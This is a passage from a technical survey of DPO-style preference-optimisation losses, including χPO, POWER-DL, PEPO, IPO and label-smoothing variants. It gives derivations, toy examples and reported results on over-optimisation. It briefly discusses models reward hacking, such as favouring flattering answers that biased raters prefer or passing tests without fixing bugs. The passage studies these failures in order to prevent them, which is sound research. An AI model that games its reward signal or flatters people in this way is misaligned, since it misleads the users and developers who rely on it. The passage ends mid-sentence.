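The papers on SPL (Slocum and colleagues), H-DPO (Omura and colleagues) and EntroPO (Yu and colleagues) did not measure reward hacking. One of SPL's quality measures came from a reward model trained on the same preference dataset as the policy, so both could have learned the same flaws. H-DPO was tested on tasks whose answers a program could check, but Omura and colleagues did not look for flaws in UltraFeedback that the model might exploit. The EntroPO study came closest, because its training signal came from tests that an agent might pass without properly fixing the bug. Yu and colleagues evaluated the agents with tests from a separate benchmark, but did not report how often a passing solution failed to fix the bug properly.

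In theory, more entropy would make a model exploit a flaw in the preference data less often, but it wouldn't help separate flawed preferences from sound ones. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one of two answers only because it flatters them. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy gives that answer almost every time, while the policy with α = 1 gives it 80% of the time. The higher coefficient would cause the same reduction if the raters preferred the answer because it was correct.

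In online training, which a later section covers, Çağatan and Akgün found that an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent over-optimisation.

### SimPO as an entropy method

Setting the cross-entropy coefficient to zero removes the reference policy from the objective. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi^* + \alpha \log Z$. The normalising term cancels as before, leaving the loss

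$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Çağatan and Akgün derive this loss as the core of SimPO, without its length normalisation or fixed margin γ. Pan and colleagues reach the same core loss by maximising entropy subject to a minimum expected reward. Their second version, which keeps the reference policy, is the SPL loss at a global temperature of 1.4 once the notation is translated.

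Length normalisation almost follows from a modified entropy objective that divides each response's contribution to the entropy by its length. It does not follow from the ordinary objective, which gives every response the same coefficient. Repeating the calculation with the coefficient $\beta/|y|$ produces SimPO's two log-probability terms plus $\beta/|y_w| - \beta/|y_l|$. With β = 2, a preferred response of 40 tokens and a rejected response of 30, this extra term is only −0.017. SimPO's much larger β does not imply a flat distribution, because dividing a β of 2 by 40 tokens gives the whole response's log-probability a coefficient of only 0.05.

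The margin γ has no counterpart in the entropy objective. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that it does part of the reference policy's job. DPO subtracts $\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ inside the sigmoid, which acts as a separate margin for each pair, whereas SimPO subtracts the same γ from every pair. In their DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model, the batch averages of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a fixed margin is a plausible substitute. But individual pairs could still differ widely, and a fixed margin cannot adapt to those differences.

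### Preference matching

If the aim is to reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the entropy coefficient has to be 1 and the reference policy has to go. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, proved this by searching for every regulariser $R(\pi)$ that makes the optimal policy proportional to $e^r$. They call such a policy preference matching. When the policy maximises the average of $r + R(\pi)$, each response must satisfy

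$$r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$$

For a matching policy, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives $(\pi R)' = -\log \pi + c$, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants can depend on the prompt, but neither affects the optimum, since $C_2/\pi$ also averages to a constant. That leaves $-\log \pi$, whose average is the entropy. In the 80/20 example, the result is exactly 80%, regardless of the reference policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum, and that the reward reflects the raters' preferences.

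In practice, the pure version often produced unreadable text. Xiao and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning and measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with the new regulariser, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48.

They suggest that the problem arises from the large number of possible responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. Suppose responses are one token long, and the only sensible one has a reward 10 units higher than each of the others. It is then about 22,000 times as likely as any one alternative, but the alternatives together still receive about 70% of the probability. The number of nonsensical alternatives grows exponentially with response length. The cross-entropy term in SPL counteracts this by favouring text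 to which the reference policy assigns high probability.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, conditional preference matching, separates meaningful responses from meaningless ones. Meaningful responses keep the regulariser $-\log \pi$, while meaningless ones get $-\log(\pi/\epsilon)$ for a very small $\epsilon$, which amounts to subtracting a large fixed penalty from their reward. The optimal policy then matches the preferences among meaningful responses.

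The experiments measured the KL divergence between the trained model's distribution and the one the reward model implies. Compared with standard RLHF, conditional matching reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). Because the measure uses the reward model as the reference, a model could score perfectly while reproducing all of the reward model's errors.

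## Penalties for thin or uncertain preference data

An entropy coefficient treats a pair judged by one rater the same as a pair judged by a thousand. Pessimism, a remedy from research on reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data barely cover. Several DPO-style losses now include it, differing mainly in how they identify uncertain responses.

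### Pessimism and coverage

Barla and colleagues illustrate the idea with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Suppose response A has an estimate of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.8, and response B has an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. If the reference policy rates them equally and β = 0.1, a policy optimised on the unadjusted estimates makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. A pessimistic method might subtract one standard error from each estimate, leaving 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Response B then becomes about 400 times as likely as A.

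Penalising A makes sense even though its true reward is as likely to lie above its estimate as below it. Training favours responses with high estimates, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. If 100 responses are all worth 1.0 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.8, the highest estimate will be about 3.0 on average. That response would rank above a well-measured response worth 2.0.

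*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how pessimism reduces overestimation errors but adds underestimation errors. It finds that "proximal" methods, which keep the policy close to the one that generated the data, are a trivial special case of methods that estimate uncertainty directly. DPO's KL penalty is proximal in this sense, at least when the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset.

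Under that same condition, coverage has a simple measure. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. A policy that copies the reference has a coefficient of 1. If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is 2 when that response has a reference probability of one half, and 1,000 when the probability is 1 in 1,000.

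A pessimistic method typically needs on the order of $C^{\pi}/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to come within ε of the true reward of another policy π. It is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy, but has no such guarantee for other policies. For a method without pessimism, such as DPO, the number of comparisons depends on the largest $C^{\pi}$ among all the policies that the model could represent. That number is far too large to be useful, because a language model can represent policies that always give some extremely rare response.

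### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this kind of pessimism. They add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

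Expanding the square gives $C^{\pi} = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, so penalising this divergence is the same as penalising poor coverage. The coefficient also limits how wrong the estimated rewards can be. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the reward of response $y$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

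Fitting the comparisons makes the average error small on the reference policy's responses, but the error on the trained policy's responses can be larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. A penalty proportional to $C^{\pi}$ grows faster than this factor, so a policy gains little by favouring responses whose estimates are unreliable.

The loss follows from the same steps as DPO. Write $q = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probability ratio of a response. The two penalties together equal the average of $f(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q-1)^2 + q \log q$ under the reference policy. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between responses can't help, which requires

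$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(q) + \text{constant}, \qquad f'(q) = q + \log q$$

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is DPO with $\log q$ replaced by $\phi(q) = q + \log q$, which researchers call the link function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(q_w) - \beta\phi(q_l)\big]\Big)$$

The KL part is necessary because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward fails. Any positive KL weight up to the full β gives the same guarantee. The clip keeps the expression between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward.

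Because of the extra $q$, a large ratio requires a much higher reward than in DPO. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 above the constant gives $\phi(q) = 10$ and a ratio of 7.9. In DPO, the same reward gives $\log q = 10$ and a ratio of about 22,000. For small ratios, $q$ is negligible next to $\log q$, so the two link functions are nearly equal.

This changes the result for the worked pair from the first section, on which two versions of a trained model had the same DPO loss of 0.403. In one version, the preferred response had gained probability and had a log-ratio of +2, while the rejected response had a log-ratio of −5. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) lowers that version's loss to 0.213. The other version, with log-ratios of −5 and −12, still has a loss of 0.403. χPO therefore favours the version without likelihood displacement, but it does little to raise the probability of a preferred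 response that has already lost most of it, because the extra term is then close to zero.

The clip also handles pairs with a single label. If $R = 1$, the gradient vanishes once the implicit reward gap reaches 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference, whereas DPO places no limit on this gap.

χPO is not a cure for preference over-confidence, though. When 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that the reference policy rates equally, neither ratio can exceed 2, so the extra penalty barely applies. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy still favours the majority's choice by about 142,000 to 1. Both responses are common under the reference policy, and χPO's pessimism concerns only rare ones.

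### The guarantee, and an example with four responses

Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability, and with the right β, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a given rival policy π. Here $J$ is true expected reward, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $V$ bounds the implicit reward gaps and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Like Liu and colleagues' bound, this one grows exponentially with $R$. The right β depends on the rival's coverage, which developers don't know. A default choice replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$ with $C^{\pi}$.

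Their example has four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. Response A has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Responses B and C each have a reference probability of 1 in 2,000, and one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, in which case the data can't show which of them is the good one.

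Suppose B is the good one but the fitted reward function scores C highest. At β = 0.05, the optimal DPO policy for that reward function outputs C 95.7% of the time, and its true expected reward is 0.02. The χPO policy outputs C 0.5% of the time and A 99.4% of the time, for a true expected reward of 0.50. The reference policy's expected reward was 0.25, so DPO made the model worse while χPO improved it.

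Raising β enough to protect DPO here makes it too conservative elsewhere. Liu and colleagues justified the supervised term in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* as an adversarial form of pessimism, but their proof assumed a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. Huang and colleagues also prove that, without this condition, the term fails on this kind of example.

The result holds only if the reference policy generated the responses and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues show that if preferences can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), no algorithm can have a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy, however many comparisons it receives. As in Liu and colleagues' theorem, a consistent bias among raters counts as part of the true reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover reward hacking. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO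 to private and corrupted data.

### χPO in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the figures are average win rates over three seeds, in per cent:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
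| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform equally well. χPO does better when training is too long or the penalty is too weak, as a defence against over-optimisation should. The protection is incomplete, since χPO still lost eight points between the second and fourth pass at the higher β.

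The comparison also favours χPO because, at the same β, its model stayed much closer to the reference policy than the DPO model did. Part of χPO's advantage may therefore come from this smaller shift, and a DPO model with a larger β might match it. Plotting win rate against KL divergence would settle this, but the study plots each against training time.

χPO has done less well in other hands. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trained Llama-3-8B models with it on two sets of prompts, from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. In their "base" settings, the responses came from other models. χPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 11.1% and 13.2%, against 18.5% and 22.5% for DPO. In their "instruct" settings, the model being trained generated the responses itself, and χPO was level with DPO or slightly ahead, at 42.1% against 40.9% and 44.3% against 44.2%.

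These experiments fit the theory fairly well, but they used chat models, so they don't show that the summarisation results fail to replicate. χPO treats a response as uncertain if the reference policy rarely produces it. This is the wrong test when other models wrote the data, and χPO then holds the model back from responses that have plenty of evidence.

### POWER-DL and two kinds of error

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two types of reward hacking caused by thin data. In Type I, a poor response with few comparisons looks good by chance, and the model learns to give it. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks bad by chance, and the model stops giving it, even if it often gave that response before training.

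"Over-optimisation" would describe the problem better than either term. The labels here are noisy but unbiased, so the model isn't exploiting a systematic flaw in the preference signal. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between statistical errors and a badly specified reward to future work.

For each type, they construct a problem with three responses. In the Type I problem, the data cover the best response well but include only one comparison involving a poor one. If the true reward gap is 1, the poor response wins that comparison 27% of the time. They prove that, at any β, DPO, IPO and SimPO have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same is true of χPO when β is at most 1/3. In the Type II problem, the initial model is already the best available, and all these methods, as well as DPO with a supervised term, can make it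 worse by more than 0.1.

Staying close to the initial model doesn't prevent either error, because the initial model's probabilities are a poor guide to which responses the data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian also object to the four-response example above, arguing that gradient training wouldn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. That is true if each response has its own parameter, as in their analysis, but a neural network shares parameters between responses.

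Their method for Type I errors, POWER, drops the reference policy. It maximises reward plus a weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\, \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad w(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}$$

against an adversary who chooses the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, as in the game that Liu and colleagues set up. Solving for the reward gives $\beta w(y)(\log \pi(y \mid x) + 1)$ plus a constant, and the adversary's part becomes a supervised term. The loss is

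$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

This is almost SimPO with a length-normalised supervised term. The small length terms, derived in the previous section from the entropy objective, replace SimPO's fixed margin. The guarantee again covers only policies that the data cover, but the data are now the actual dataset, whichever model wrote it. Weighting by $1/|y|$ also improves the bound, which grows with the logarithm of response length instead of the length itself.

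POWER solves the Type I problem exactly once the supervised term is strong enough, but still fails on the Type II problem. Dynamic labels, the "DL" in POWER-DL, address that. Each pair's label $\ell$ starts at 1, meaning full trust in the rater, and drifts towards the model's own current preference. For a pair whose recorded labels all agree, let $d$ be the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. Each step makes the changes

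$$d \leftarrow d + \alpha\mu\,\big(\ell - \sigma(d)\big), \qquad \ell \leftarrow \ell - \gamma\,\big(\ell - \sigma(d)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that involve this pair, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ sets how fast labels drift. Both changes shrink the difference $\ell - \sigma(d)$, and training on the pair stops when it reaches zero. If the pair is rare, the label does nearly all the moving. For small steps, the gap can never grow by more than $\alpha\mu/\gamma$. Starting from $d = 0$, a pair with $\alpha\mu/\gamma = 0.1$ ends with the model preferring the labelled response 51% of the time, so one stray comparison changes almost nothing. With a ratio of 20, the final preference is 89%. Fixed label smoothing, by contrast, softens every label by the same amount.

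In a real preference dataset, most pairs appear only once, so they all have the same tiny $\mu$ and the formula can't distinguish well-supported labels from stray ones. If dynamic labels work in a language model, it is presumably because training on similar pairs also moves $d$. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it treats each pair in isolation.

### What POWER-DL's scores show

Rashidinejad and Tian report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Both come from one setting, in which they trained Llama-3-8B on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs written by other models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for all four Llama settings, in per cent:

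| Setting | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL's gain over DPO is 13 points in its best setting and 4 to 6 points in the others. In the best setting, SimPO achieves about half of that gain without any pessimism, and dynamic labels contribute 2 of the 13 points. On Arena-Hard, POWER-DL beat DPO by 3.1 to 5.2 points in the other three settings, and χPO scored a point higher than POWER-DL in one of them.

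These better scores don't establish that POWER-DL reduced reward hacking. Rashidinejad and Tian infer that it did from two patterns. First, POWER-DL kept or improved the initial model's skills, with gains of up to 7.0 points on GSM8K, while SimPO sometimes reduced mathematical ability considerably. This is reasonable evidence against over-optimisation. Second, they report larger gains in the base settings, where the data differ more from the initial model. This holds for HelpSteer2 but hardly for UltraFeedback, where the AlpacaEval gain was 4.5 points in the base setting and 4.8 in the instruct setting. No experiment deliberately added flawed labels or checked whether POWER-DL helped most on prompts where the data were thin.

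### Penalties from an explicit uncertainty estimate

A developer who has an estimate $u(y)$ of how uncertain each response's reward is can use it directly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* subtracts $u$ from the reward in the original objective. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m + u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)$$

An uncertain preferred response widens the apparent margin, so the pair's gradient weight falls. In the worked pair, where $\beta m = 0.7$, setting $u(y_w) = 1$ and $u(y_l) = 0$ lowers the weight from 0.33 to 0.15. An uncertain rejected response narrows the apparent margin and raises the weight, so training pushes that response down harder. If both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the loss is ordinary DPO, even though caution seems most needed when both are highly uncertain.

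The paper's preferred version therefore multiplies the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where τ sets the strength of the penalty, and arrives at

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(e^{u(y_w)/\tau}\, \hat r_w - e^{u(y_l)/\tau}\, \hat r_l\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The derivation is approximate because the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only when the two uncertainties are equal, and the loss omits the remainder when they differ.

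When the uncertainties are equal, this loss is DPO with β multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. A larger β increases the gradient at the start of training, because the gradient is proportional to $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the first step, and the gradient is smaller than it would be at 0.1 only once the margin $m$ passes about 9. The penalty therefore leads to a narrower margin on uncertain pairs, but doesn't reduce how much the model learns from them at first.

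The experiment used GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million parameters) on Anthropic's HH dataset and estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models. The penalised losses performed better overall than DPO and, as the theory predicts, gave better completions for prompts whose recorded responses were highly uncertain. A result from so small a model is only weak evidence about current ones. An ensemble also measures how much its members disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If all of them were trained on ratings from people who reward flattery, they will all score flattery highly and the estimated uncertainty will be low.

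Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, gives uncertain pairs more weight on purpose. The method, DualLoop-DPO, sets β for each batch to

$$\beta = \beta_{\mathrm{base}}\,(1 + \lambda \tilde H)$$

where $\tilde H$ is the batch's entropy and λ = 4. A slower loop raises $\beta_{\mathrm{base}}$ when the model drifts further from the reference policy than a target allows, and lowers it when the model drifts less. Chai wants the larger early gradient, so that the model learns to separate responses it finds hard to tell apart.

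Chai differs from the pessimistic methods in what it takes uncertainty to mean. A model should train harder on a pair if it is unsure because it hasn't yet learned an available lesson, but if the label is unreliable, training harder means memorising noise. Chai assumes the first case and supports this with a modest check. Judging 90 prompts three times changed about 7% of the verdicts, whether entropy was high or low.

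Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on roughly 300 UltraFeedback pairs with a single random seed. Two judge models preferred DualLoop-DPO to DPO with a fixed β in 86% of comparisons, and to the untrained model in 87%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the fixed-β model had beaten the untrained one about 88% of the time in an earlier round. If the judges' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, DualLoop-DPO should have beaten the untrained model about 98% of the time. The judges agreed only moderately with each other. Against another method that adapts β, GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO in 91% of comparisons and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 64%.

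Two of Chai's tests measure behaviour more directly. On prompts that invite flattery or contain false premises, the judges found DualLoop-DPO more truthful and less sycophantic than fixed-β DPO in 75% of comparisons. On Anthropic's safety prompts, they preferred it to the untrained model only 30.5% of the time, although the fixed-β model did worse. The flattery result is encouraging, but it isn't a test of reward hacking either, because nobody had established that the training pairs rewarded flattery.

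### An ensemble that needs no data distribution

χPO needs data that the reference policy generated, which rules out datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, some of them proprietary. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO to work without this requirement. It divides the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one model on each, using a DPO loss with a small added margin that makes the estimates more cautious. All the models share one frozen network and differ only in small add-on sets of parameters, each between 0.5% and 1.5% of the network's size, so the ensemble needs little extra memory.

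To generate text, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, after a correction that puts the members on the same scale, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Ignoring the correction, suppose two members rate three responses as follows:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 60% | 2% | 31% | 5% |
| Response B | 30% | 40% | 35% | 71% |
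| Response C | 10% | 58% | 34% | 24% |

Response B wins because both ensemble members give it a fairly high probability. A response that looks good by chance in one subset of the data seldom looks good in the others, so disagreement between members can be used to detect thin data without knowing who wrote the responses.

Barla and colleagues constructed a toy problem with three responses, in which the best one made up 93% of the data but had a reference probability of only 0.025%. χPO treated the low reference probability as a sign of uncertainty and failed to select that response despite its support in the data, while PEPO selected it.

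The proof that PEPO needs only the rival policy to be well covered by the data applies to problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of responses. The theory also calls for a large ensemble, such as 32 members for one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure. In practice, two or three members worked best, because each extra member leaves less data for the others. A similar guarantee for neural networks remains an open problem.

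On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best checkpoint, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The levelling off is good evidence against over-optimisation because it shows across whole training runs rather than at a single checkpoint. Like the other methods, PEPO hasn't been tested on a preference signal with a known flaw, and its ensemble members would share any bias present throughout the dataset.

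PEPO makes generation slower. The exact method draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the others agree. In the example above, this takes 2.4 attempts on average, and more when the members disagree. For their main results, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token. PEPO also produces no single set of trained weights, so developers can use it only as the last stage of training.

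### What pessimism gives up

All these guarantees are relative to policies that the data cover. If the best response to a prompt is missing from the dataset, a pessimistic method will avoid it.

Suppose instead that the fitted reward function in the four-response example picks C, and C really is the good response. DPO's expected reward is then 0.98, while χPO's is still 0.50, because it hardly ever gives C. If B and C are equally likely to be the good response, both methods average 0.50. In this example, pessimism protects against the worst case but doesn't improve the average. It is more likely to help with real language, because most text that no dataset covers is nonsense and a wrong guess usually does more harm than a right one does good.

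How many good responses a cautious method rules out depends on what it treats as uncertain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores, then trains the policy against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Removing the KL penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model but not with the cautious one. Without the penalty, training against the cautious model found a high-quality policy at a large KL divergence from the reference, which a KL penalty would have excluded. This suggests that penalising distance from the reference policy discards good responses that the data could have supported, though the experiment used an explicit reward model and may not carry over to DPO-style losses.

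Responses that the data don't cover at all are a harder case. A model trained to avoid them never produces them, so raters never judge them and the gap in the data persists. Only new comparisons can close it, which is a reason to be wary of pessimism just before online training.

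## Calibrating the size of the implicit reward

Pessimistic methods restrain a model where the data are sparse. A blunter approach fixes in advance how large the implicit reward should be on every pair and penalises any departure from that size. Researchers call this calibration because it puts the implicit reward on the same scale as an assumed true reward. The next section covers the separate question of whether a model's confidence in its answers is accurate.

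### IPO's finite target

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap in reward is the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale. Raising the chance of being preferred from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built IPO by maximising the probability itself, minus the usual KL penalty. Write $g(y)$ for the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to a random response from the policy that generated the data. Repeating DPO's derivation with $g$ in place of the reward gives the optimal log-ratio margin

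$$m^* = \frac{g(y_w) - g(y_l)}{\beta}$$

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, this margin can never exceed $1/\beta$.

Nobody needs to estimate $g$ to train the model. Each labelled pair supplies two regression targets, $1/\beta$ for the margin in the labelled order and zero for the reverse order. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

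and the squared term on the right is the IPO loss. With β = 0.1 the target is a margin of 5. The worked pair from the first section has a margin of 7, so its IPO loss is 4 and the next training step narrows the margin.

When 80% of the labels on a pair favour one response, IPO's targets average 3, compared with DPO's 13.9. If the reference policy rates the two responses equally, the IPO policy picks the majority's choice 95% of the time. A β of about 0.22 would lower this to 80%, matching the label split. The same β gives 61% for a 60/40 split and 91% for a unanimous vote, so IPO can match the raters fairly closely across the range.

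Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. In one, each of the three possible pairs was labelled once, and one response won both of its comparisons. DPO gave that response all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. The earlier scaling study found that, with language models, IPO still over-optimised, but less than DPO.

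The target applies only to the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO does not keep the probability of either response close to its reference value. In the worked pair, the version where both responses had become much less likely also has a margin of 7, so it has the same loss of 4. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses another three-response example to show that IPO, like DPO, leaves responses outside the data unconstrained.

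A fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 5, so if the reference policy favours the rejected response by 30, a model with zero loss still favours it by 25.

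### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, reaches a finite margin by assuming that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. It mixes the DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the slope of this loss with respect to $\beta m$ is $\sigma(\beta m) - (1-\varepsilon)$. The slope is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the best margin is

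$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

An assumed error rate of 10% gives $\beta m = \log 9 = 2.20$, or a margin of 22.0 at β = 0.1. Above that margin, the gradient changes sign and reduces the margin.

A margin of 22 is finite but still large. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, this margin makes the response labelled as preferred about 3.5 billion times as likely as the other. To match IPO's target of 5 at the same β, a developer would have to assume that 38% of the labels are wrong.

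Smoothing also counts disagreement twice when the labels already show it. On the pair with an 80/20 split, an ε of 0.1 acts as if the split were 74/26 and cuts the best margin from 13.9 to 10.5. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, identify this bias and propose to subtract the opposite label's loss where cDPO adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

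If random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. Its gradient weight is DPO's plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, whereas cDPO's is DPO's minus ε. The rDPO weight therefore never falls to zero, and the loss on a pair with one label has no lower bound. Correcting for noisy labels in this way works against limiting the margin.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 1,000 steps the average rewards were:

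| Loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

The two losses with finite targets did worse than plain DPO. cDPO may have done worse because it weakens a preference that label noise has already weakened. If the flipped labels are spread evenly over similar pairs and ε is set to the true flip rate of 0.4, the 60/40 split acts like 52/48, which leaves almost no preference to learn. cDPO also trailed DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with ε = 0.1, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate over the supervised model's by 39.2% with cDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 51.2% with rDPO.

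### A target for each response

IPO and cDPO leave likelihood displacement possible because they act only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, gave each log-ratio a target of its own. Write $a$ for the log-ratio of the preferred response and $b$ for that of the rejected one. The full loss is

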